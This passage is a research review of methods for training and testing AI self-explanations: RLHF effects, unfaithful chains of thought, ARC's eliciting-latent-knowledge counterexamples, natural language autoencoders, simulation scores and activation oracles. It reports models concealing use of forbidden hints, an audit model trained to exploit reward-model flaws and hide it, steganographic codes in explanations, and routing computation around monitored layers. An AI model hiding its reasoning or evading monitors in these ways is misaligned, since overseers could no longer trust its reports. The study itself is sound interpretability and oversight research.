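These experiments used older models, but later work has found the same pattern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared an assistant before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, an increase of 48% over the original model. On a benchmark about political neutrality, weasel words increased by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, and unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by about 4% each. However, these are faults in ordinary answers, not in explanations of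 how a model works.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied explanations more directly by looking at chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In one task, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B solved algebra problems with a "math book" in its prompt that contained the solution, which it was instructed not to use. In the other, the model chose "he" or "she" to complete a sentence about someone with a stated profession, and was instructed not to rely on stereotypes.

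The researchers tested whether the model used the forbidden cue by removing the cue and running the model again. Even before further training, having the solutions raised the model's accuracy on the algebra problems by 18.1 percentage points, but raised the rate at which it mentioned using them by only 1.6 points.

A reward model then chose the best of 16 responses. On the algebra problems, accuracy with the solution present rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while mentions of the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. But accuracy also rose when the solution was absent, and the gap between the two conditions shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so the reward model was mostly choosing better answers rather than more copied ones. The result was clearer for pronouns, where the gap in stereotyped answers with and without the profession widened from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while the share of responses that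 mentioned the profession's influence rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

This happens because the reward model receives only the text. It gives a low score to a response that admits breaking the instructions and a high score to one that breaks them without saying so and gets the answer right. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a human judge who saw only the text would have the same limitation.

Their remedy is to give the judge the result of an intervention. If removing the cue changes the model's answer, they add a sentence to the response, before the reward model scores it, admitting that the model used the cue. In a stricter version, they add the sentence only if the original answer also matches the cue. They add it whether or not the model had already confessed, so hiding the cue no longer brings a higher reward. They then trained the language model to prefer the responses that scored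 best. These are the percentages of test questions on which it followed the cue without mentioning it and answered differently once the cue was gone:

| Training | Algebra | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Reward model sees only the text | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Sentence added if the answer changes | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Stricter version | 23.6% | 12.3% |

The remedy roughly halved the problem for pronouns. On the algebra problems, the stricter version brought the share of misleading explanations back to about its original level, nearly a quarter. Ferreira and colleagues tested the remedy only on these two tasks. They also knew in advance which cue to remove, whereas someone who asks a model for an explanation usually wants to find out what the cues are.

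### Correcting for what raters believe

Lang and Forré propose to keep human feedback but interpret it in light of what the evaluators believe. In an early RLHF experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, and their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. If developers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have learned from the same approval that people value grasping.

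In this theory, a person's feedback depends on how strongly she believes each feature to be present, while the true value depends on how strongly it is present:

feedback = sum of (believed strength × how much she values the feature)

true value = sum of (actual strength × how much she values the feature)

Developers who know the believed strengths can try to solve the first equation for what she values and use the second to score the behaviour. Lang and Forré prove that this works if her beliefs vary enough to separate the features; otherwise, some ambiguity remains.

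The ambiguity would be a serious problem for explanations. If a rater believes that every explanation is exactly as faithful as it is clear, a developer can learn from her ratings only how much she values the two qualities together. To separate them, the developer would have to give her explanations that she knows are clear but false. The proposal could then show that people want faithful explanations, but scoring a new explanation by the second equation would still require knowing how faithful it actually is, which her ratings cannot provide.

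### Testing explanations by intervention

Another reply is that people do not have to judge whether an explanation is true, because experiments can test it. Ferreira and colleagues used an experiment to correct a reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses interventions to train the explainer itself, which describes in words why a reward model prefers one response to another. The method tests these descriptions by making counterfactual changes in both directions and observing how the reward model reacts, and it trains the explainer to produce descriptions that do well on these tests. For several reward models, this made the descriptions more faithful and better at predicting the model's preferences. The descriptions also revealed possible biases, which the researchers used to make the reward model harder to exploit.

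This answers the objection that nobody can check an explanation, at least when its claims are specific enough to test. The model is still under pressure to exploit whatever determines its reward, which is now the test instead of the rater. In one proposal for the vault with the same aim, a developer finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter switch from "safe" to "gone", reruns the rest of the predictor, and asks the reporter further questions. People then check whether the answers are consistent with each other. If the reporter reads the part of the predictor that represents the diamond, its other answers should change sensibly too.

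ARC's counterexample is a reporter that checks one fixed part of the predictor for signs of interference. If it finds none, it simulates a person watching the video. If it finds some, it reads the interference as a code for which hypothetical situation to discuss, and answers as a person imagining that situation would. Changing the checked part takes only a small edit, so the developer's search finds that edit, and the answers are perfectly consistent with one another.

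No trained model is known to do this, but the directions studied by Makelov and colleagues and the alignment maps studied by Sutter and colleagues could give misleading results in causal tests for related reasons. An explainer trained on intervention tests needs to be tested on interventions that were not used in its training.

Training on such tests carries a further risk when the explainer and the explained model are the same. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* calls it "almost definitely a very bad idea" to train a language model directly on the output of interpretability tools, unless the tools are good enough to detect any problematic thought. Otherwise the model may learn to think in ways that the tools miss. OpenAI takes a similar precaution with written reasoning. It stated in September 2026 that it hides the chain of thought from automated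 graders during training. A separate explainer is safer in this respect because training it does not change the network it describes. It may still learn to write false descriptions, but researchers can run a different test on that network.

### Asking people to predict rather than approve

People can provide a training signal other than their approval. Lage and colleagues, for example, asked people to work out a decision tree's output rather than asking whether the tree seemed clear. They scored the trees by how quickly people answered, not by how many answers were correct. A developer could instead reward an explanation when it helps people correctly predict what a network will do.

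The vault example shows how this can still go wrong. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and covered the camera with a picture of it, and the developer rewards the reporter for helping a person predict the next part of the video. If the reporter truthfully answers that the diamond is gone, she will probably expect to see an empty pedestal, but the video will still show the diamond. If it answers that the diamond is safe, she will correctly expect to see the diamond. ARC therefore considers the human simulator more useful than the direct translator by this measure, because the simulator can predict what the video will show and its answers assume that the world works as the person expects.

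Choosing the questions more carefully seems to be the right response. Predictions favour a true explanation only when a false one would lead to a different prediction, so ordinary sums would not show that Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is false. To choose such questions, a developer needs some idea of which false explanations to expect, and the questions must be easy enough for people to attempt.

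### Readable text without raters

A developer may not need anyone's judgement during the search. Language models are trained on human writing and already produce text that people can follow. She could start from such a model, reward its explanations for something a machine can check, and penalise it for drifting from ordinary text. Natural language autoencoders, for example, reward a description if a second model can rebuild the original activation from it.

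This is a good reply to the claim that the search needs a signal from people. People still determine what counts as readable, but they do so through the training text they wrote, so the explainer has no rater to persuade. However, a description that is useful to a machine may not inform a person.

ARC received many proposals to train the reporter to be useful to another AI, most commonly by helping it guess the predictor's activations. The simplest way for the reporter to cheat is steganography, which means hiding a message in ordinary-looking text. If it can choose among four equivalent wordings at each of ten places in an answer, it can send 20 bits of information that no human reader will notice. The other AI could use these bits even if the answer itself were false.

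Developers can make this harder by standardising the wording, or by allowing only short answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other. ARC replies that a reporter could hide the message in the content instead. It could make up details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, and use them as a code. Banning irrelevant questions would rule out details like these, but people also cannot check from the video whether somebody has tampered with the camera, so a reporter could use that answer in the code too. ARC was unsure whether a reporter could do this efficiently, and gave prizes to proposals that only this counterexample could defeat.

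An explainer that starts as a language model also favours explanations that people would have written, such as carrying the 1 when adding. When a network does something people would not, the reward for accuracy therefore has to be strong enough to overcome this bias.

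## Explanations trained to let a second model rebuild the activation

A developer can train a model to explain activations without asking anyone to rate the explanations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues do this with two language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor receives only the text and has to reproduce the activation. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the higher the verbaliser's reward. The pair is called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), because an autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and restore its input. Researchers trained most earlier verbalisers on questions about activations, using answers they already knew.

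In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its announcement of the method, Anthropic explains that it uses this reward because nobody knows what an activation really represents, so nobody can check a description of it directly. Anthropic therefore counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Most of the later research is about whether such descriptions also tell a reader something true.

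### How the training works

Both models start as copies of the model under study, whose own weights stay fixed. The verbaliser gets a prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where the vector for one of the prompt's tokens would normally go. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map converts its activation at the last token into a guess at the original. If h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and R(z) is the guess from description z, then

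loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. For example, if guessing h̄ gave an average error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7.

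The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent on the loss. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning instead, because gradients do not pass through a choice of words. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation h, each description z gets the reward −‖h − R(z)‖², and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that this objective does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. Readability comes from two additions, a warm start and a penalty.

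The warm start is needed because a copy that has never received an activation as input writes nonsense about it. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to summarise the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then fine-tuned the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activations at the ends of the snippets, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. For a snippet about Korean history that broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude noted the formal style of a historical chronicle and the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. Claude saw the snippets but not the activations, so its summaries are guesses about what the model might represent. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

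During reinforcement learning, the penalty grows as the verbaliser's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start, so departing from the style of Claude's summaries reduces its reward. In some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising, which shows that a high FVE doesn't require text that people can read.

ARC had worried that an explainer trained to help another model would hide messages in its wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the text's meaning rather than its phrasing. But translation preserves false statements. If the verbaliser used the name of the wrong king as a code for some property of the activation, the French version would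 name the same king and the FVE would hardly change.

### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

The most direct evidence comes from editing a description and observing the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbaliser's text already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

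h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. From about α = 0.5, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". At α = 0.5 the added vector is half as long as the activation, so the warnings of Grant and colleagues about activations outside the normal range apply. A stricter test replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

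The edit might also have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The description named no number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in it, the model gave odd numbers more often. This behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

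A description can also suggest a cause that nobody had thought of. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the verbaliser's texts kept mentioning that language long before the model used it. In one of them, the Russian references appeared before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is good evidence for NLAs as a source of hypotheses, because the confirmation didn't depend on the verbaliser.

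The auditing benchmark measured usefulness more systematically. Its target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 flaws in reward models. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An auditor model had to discover that the target had learned that its habits exploited flaws in reward models. Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

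The NLA's training text did not mention the study, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the target, so it had learned about the study from the same documents. It might have supplied some of this knowledge itself rather than reading it from the activation. This matters a lot to someone who wants to know what caused a particular output, though hardly at all to an auditor who wants to know what the target has learned. The advantage also disappeared when auditors could search the pretraining documents, which worked well without the NLA. NLAs didn't help auditors find significantly more of the target's odd habits either.

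In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that the text depends on the activation. They added and subtracted activations for single words, as in king − man + woman, and gave the result to the verbalisers that Anthropic had released for four open models. The text included the expected word, here "queen", in 80% to 87% of cases and almost never included the subtracted word. In some analogies, the text for the third word alone ("woman") never included the answer, but the text for the combined activation still did 77% to 82% of the time. No prompt had produced the combined activation, so the verbaliser could not have been repeating a prompt. The same method revealed most of the secret words that researchers had fine-tuned other models to conceal.

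### Confabulation

The descriptions also contain many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim about that text. Claims about themes were correct more often than claims about particulars:

| Kind of claim | Supported by the text |
|---|---|
| Theme, such as "historical records of the Joseon dynasty" | 64% |
| Named person, place or thing | 28% |
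| Specific detail, such as a quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a real chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur when the verbaliser described neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore advise reading for recurring themes and giving little weight to any single statement.

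These figures cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check. A statement such as "the model suspects a test" is about the model, and nobody has measured how often such statements are false. The figures may also overstate how often explanations are wrong. A language model represents words it expects to write as well as words it has read, so a claim can lack support in the text and still be true of the activation. The rabbit at the end of the first line was an example. But this can't excuse an invented quotation that the verbaliser presents as part of the text.

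### What reconstruction rewards

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat throughout training. They had some reason to expect it to fall, because deleting a single true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, though this effect was noisy.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. Even so, a separate language model that saw only the description picked out the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least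 96% of the time.

One example shows that a description can be useful even when it is false. The source text gave a performer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbaliser offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but a reconstructor can still infer from them that the text gives somebody's real name, and perhaps something about its spelling.

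An experiment on the warm start suggests that an NLA can work with almost no true claims. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. One began with ordinary summaries by Claude. For the other, they told Claude to write only false statements related to each snippet. They counted a claim as plausible if it was true of the snippet.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
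|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false statements ended with nearly the same score, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA less truthful.

There are two possible reasons for the high score. The reconstructor may rely mostly on the last word of the snippet, which Claude nearly always quoted correctly even when it was supposed to lie. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the false statements may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn to decode.

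The experiment used one fairly old model with 7 billion parameters, a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup for that model, and another language model to judge plausibility. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was right far more often, though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. Larger models may therefore produce much better descriptions, and the comparison is also a reason not to use FVE as a measure of truth.

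In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found evidence for both padding and codes. He took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions by the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, replaced each with a false alternative, and found that the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The reconstruction score held up when he paraphrased the descriptions but fell sharply when he hid their content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of a description rather than its particular facts.

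The codes appeared in small models trained on template stories, where Dingeto knew every fact. In all five runs of the standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on false statements. One was about a fact the model had not yet read, so the activation could not have contained it. When Dingeto used a different reconstructor that had not trained with that verbaliser, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. ARC had imagined a reporter that sends messages by inventing facts about the far side of the moon, and these small models did something similar without any reward for secrecy. Nobody has shown that the released NLAs do this.

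### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a description might explain nothing even if every claim it makes about the text is true. They imagine a description in two parts. The first identifies the activation by listing typical words on which it occurs, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The second explains what the activation does, for example that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. If the reconstructor can find the activation from the words alone, deleting the explanation does not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new wording moves the reconstructed vector.

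An early result from Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, fits this account. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Chalnev took this to confirm that the training worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear classifiers were better than his verbaliser at sorting the same activations into categories.

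Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion experiment in the same way. Deleting a false claim worsened the reconstruction more when the claim was close to the subject than when it was unrelated. They argue that this is expected if the reconstructor responds to closeness, and that true claims matter more mainly because they tend to be the closest. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment did not test claims about what the model was doing.

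They accept that the edits to "rabbit" and "reward" changed the model's behaviour, but point out that this evidence comes from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score. The evidence also doesn't establish what the activation represents. Changing "reward" to "penalty" might alter a belief about the grader, a representation of the instructions, or just a tendency to give one kind of number.

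This matters most for claims that a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reports signs of such suspicion on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Steering the model towards this suspicion made the signs more common, while making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce them or leave them unchanged. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing only how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's true belief. They recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and then testing those by other means, which may not exist for hidden beliefs and aims.

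The argument is convincing about what can be concluded from the score, but it does not show that the explanatory claims are usually false. In the auditing benchmark, the verbaliser correctly described the target's habits as known biases of reward models, which went beyond identifying the topic. Researchers could confirm this only because they had put that knowledge into the target themselves.

### Proposed repairs

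Lek and colleagues change the reward. They show that the usual one gives no credit for some true information. In their example, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and a description narrows this to "right or left". The reconstructor still has to guess one direction. If it guesses "right", the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, which averages 2. Without the description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 for the four directions, which also average 2. The description rules out half the possibilities but does not raise the expected reward, because that depends only on the average of the activations that remain possible.

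Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation and asks it to remove the noise. If the blurred copy could equally well have come from "right" or "up", a description that shows which one it was now earns a reward. In evaluations judged entirely by language models, this reduced the share of unsupported claims on the three open models from 84% to 72%, 78% to 61% and 81% to 73%. Questions about the source text were about as easy to answer in these evaluations from the new descriptions as from the old ones. But most claims were still unsupported, and the new reward still doesn't require descriptions to be true.

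Dingeto changes the model under study instead. His method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers during that model's training and rewards the model for keeping chosen facts easy to read from one layer:

loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss

The weight w sets how much the classifiers count. In the template stories, verbalisers trained on the resulting models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the share of correct statements rose only from 6% to 44%. A separate classifier was more reliable than the verbaliser's text. It ranked a random true statement above a random false one 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% without RECAP. Any harm to the model's ordinary predictions was too small to distinguish from zero.

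RECAP protects only facts that somebody chose in advance, and the effect fades within a few hundred steps of further training without the classifiers. RECAP also ensures only that the layer holds a fact, not that the model uses it, and patching that layer barely changed the model's behaviour. Dingeto warns that a model could route its computation around the part that researchers monitor.

Šekrst and Geld would keep the training the same but change how researchers report the results. They would print the identifying and explanatory parts of a description separately and mark each explanation as a hypothesis until it has passed an intervention. A researcher would test an explanation by editing it and running both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score is not evidence for the explanation. If it changes, she can steer the model with the difference between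 the two reconstructions, as in the rhyme experiment, and see whether the model behaves as the explanation implies. This is a sensible precaution and takes little effort, but it is still uncertain what a successful steering experiment shows.

### Comparison with RLHF

Although no rater takes part in training an NLA, the training resembles RLHF in several ways.

| | RLHF | Natural language autoencoder |
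|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | A reward model fitted to people's choices | The reconstructor's error |
| What can earn reward by mistake | Errors that raters overlook | False statements that help to rebuild the activation |
| What limits drift | A penalty for moving away from the original model | A penalty for moving away from the warm-started verbaliser |
| How human preferences enter | Through the ratings | Through the summaries and the models' earlier training |

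Both methods replace a quality that is hard to measure with one that a machine can score, and the score can rise while the original quality falls. Dingeto ran into this problem again when he rewarded a verbaliser for making claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose because the verbaliser merged and rearranged its sentences, but a separate check of individual claims showed no improvement.

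An NLA's reconstructor and verbaliser are trained together, and both do better if they develop a private convention. Ordinary RLHF lacks this further weakness because human raters have no incentive to learn such a convention. Testing the text on a reconstructor from a separate training run, as Dingeto did, would expose some of these conventions.

Training a verbaliser also produces different faults from RLHF. Wen et al. found that RLHF made wrong answers harder for people to detect, because it rewarded persuading them. A verbaliser is not rewarded for persuading a reader, and Fraser-Taliente et al. and Lek et al. both found that its writing got worse during training. Readers can easily notice three incompatible names for one performer, but not a false statement about the model's motives written with the fluency that comes from the warm start.

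The warm start also reintroduces human preferences. Šekrst and Geld point out that the verbaliser is a language model already trained to behave as an assistant, and that another such model wrote the summaries it learned from. Any habits those models have in describing themselves could carry over into its explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their prompt for the summaries "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary text instead of conversations with an assistant.

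Reinforcement learning removes some of these biases but not others. In another experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers added to every summary a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence vanished from the verbaliser's output within 100 of about 780 training steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies gives the reconstructor no information. False statements that varied with the text survived. A human-like story about the model's motives would also vary with the text, so it could survive whether or not it was true.

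People also decide which parts of the output to believe. Anthropic's researchers look for themes and try to confirm them independently. Someone who skips the confirmation has to choose among many claims, most of them possibly false, and may well choose those that match her suspicions.

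## Explanations scored by how well they predict the model

A natural language autoencoder can earn its reward with false descriptions. Researchers can instead score an explanation by treating it as a set of predictions about the model and comparing them with measurements. A wrong prediction lowers the score, whether or not anyone finds the explanation convincing. The meaning of a high score depends on what the researchers measured.

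### Simulation scores

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had GPT-4 write a short description of each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). GPT-4 then used only the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of several texts. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. OpenAI reports in its summary that more than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

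A high score is evidence about when a neuron is active, but not about how later layers use it. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. The description "active on full stops" would get the same score in either case, and also if no later layer used the neuron.

High-scoring descriptions are often wrong even about when the neuron is active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) explains how this can happen. The score uses ten texts, five in which the neuron is most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about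 0.5%. The description will almost certainly get a perfect score, although it is wrong about 2001. EleutherAI, a research organisation, also describes this kind of scoring as biased towards broad descriptions. For example, if a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", an explanation that mentions only the word "stop" is too broad.

Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8 and tested them on sentences chosen to expose both kinds of error. On average, 64% of the phrases that fitted a description activated its neuron, and only 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted its description.

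Huang and colleagues also used interchange interventions to test whether the neurons had a causal role. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the values they have on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". The researchers ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions linked them to a concept, such as numbers, verbs or places, and swapped the values of the highest-ranked ones in this way. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones.

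Part of the problem may be that the explanations describe single neurons. Huang and colleagues never found one neuron whose value alone changed the model's answer, so even a flawless description of a neuron could have failed this test. But the descriptions were also a poor way to choose groups of neurons. The effects were much larger when Huang and colleagues chose neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words.

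### Verbalisers trained on known answers

If researchers know the right answer to a question about an activation, they can also use that answer to train a verbaliser. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) get such answers from instructions. They put an instruction such as "Be a pirate" before a question such as "What color is the sky?" and record the model's activations. The verbaliser receives the activations with the question "What is the model's goal?" and learns to answer "To sail the Seven Seas." In many examples, Pan and colleagues withhold the activations at the instruction, since the verbaliser could otherwise read the word "pirate" from them. The activations at the later words still contain some information about the instruction.

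The dataset has 16,732 examples. After training, the verbaliser could answer questions about a hidden persona from the activations on a user's message. It was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4, which saw the message and the model's reply.

The known answers are facts about the prompt, so they are true of the activations only if the model has processed the instruction. Pan and colleagues also used a stronger model, OpenAI's o1-preview, to write the replies in the training dialogues, because it followed the instructions better than the model under study. The verbaliser may therefore learn partly what a model better at following instructions would do.

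Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on a wider mixture of about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive, and a task in which the verbaliser predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that the activations came from. They tested the resulting "activation oracles" on models with secrets, including models trained to give hints about a word without ever stating it. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model, though it had never trained on activations from models altered in this way.

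An oracle can also succeed by text inversion, which means reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that text. To test whether oracles could do more, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, then gave them a prompt that contained only a name. The oracle had to find other facts, such as the person's favourite food, in the activations. For the open models, oracles answered such questions correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figure was 35%. The oracles had learned to do more than read the prompt, but most of their answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues add that an oracle often guesses when it has little information, because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

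In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute some of these faults to the training questions. They argue that many LatentQA questions ask for details that are hard to recover from the activations, which may teach the verbaliser to guess or give vague answers. For their replacement dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning into two parts and wrote questions about the second that might be answerable from the first part's activations but not from its text. Training on these questions raised the average score on a new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and several smaller changes raised it to 0.435.

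The improved oracles still often give made-up answers. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On a test with secret words, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases still had an answer.

### Training on the results of interventions

None of these training answers come from changing the model's internal state. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, use interventions to supply the correct answers for two of their three tasks. Each task pairs a target model, whose weights stay fixed, with an explainer that they train to answer questions about it:

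- **Feature descriptions.** The explainer receives a direction in the target's residual stream and describes the inputs that activate it. The correct answers are existing labels for features from a sparse autoencoder.
- **Activation patching.** The target completes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of". The explainer has to say whether patching in activations from "Rome is the capital of" would change the completion, and if so to what.
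- **Input ablation.** The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: B". The explainer has to say whether the answer would change without the hint, and if so to what.

For the patching task, Li and colleagues first ran the experiments on the target model, dividing its layers into four blocks. For each patch, they averaged the second sentence's activations at one token across the layers of one block, then inserted the average into every layer of that block. They chose the examples so that, at each position and in each block, half the patches changed the output. This prevented an explainer from scoring well just by learning that patches at the subject usually change the output.

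Let q be a question about the target and T(q) the answer that the experiment gave. The explainer learns to minimise

loss = average of −log p(T(q) | q)

where p is the probability that the explainer gives to the correct answer. The experiment fixes the answer before the explainer writes anything, so writing more persuasively brings no reward, unlike in RLHF.

These are the results for the two intervention tasks, with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, as the target:

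| What the explainer had to get right | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching: whether the output changes, and to what | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Patching: the new output only | 71.0% | 65.4% | 18.8% |
| Hint removed: whether the answer changes, and to what | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Hint removed: the new answer only | 90.6% | 71.6% | 35.3% |

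Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, although Li and colleagues had arranged for about half the answers to change. Training on the experimental results largely corrected this underestimate for this type of hint. Ferreira and colleagues had found a similar failure to mention forbidden cues.

The patching result is less useful in practice. An explainer that is wrong about more than a third of patches cannot replace the experiments, though it might help researchers decide which ones to run. It also has the same limits as the experiments it learned from. Inserting an averaged vector into a whole block of layers may put the target in a state it never reaches by itself. An explainer can correctly predict the result even if that state is irrelevant to ordinary runs. Li and colleagues say that people must check these explanations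 with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### A model as its own explainer

Li and colleagues asked whether a model can be trained to explain itself better than other models can explain it, an idea they call the privileged access hypothesis. They acknowledge that "itself" is used loosely, because the explainer starts as a copy of the target model and then changes during training, while the target stays the same.

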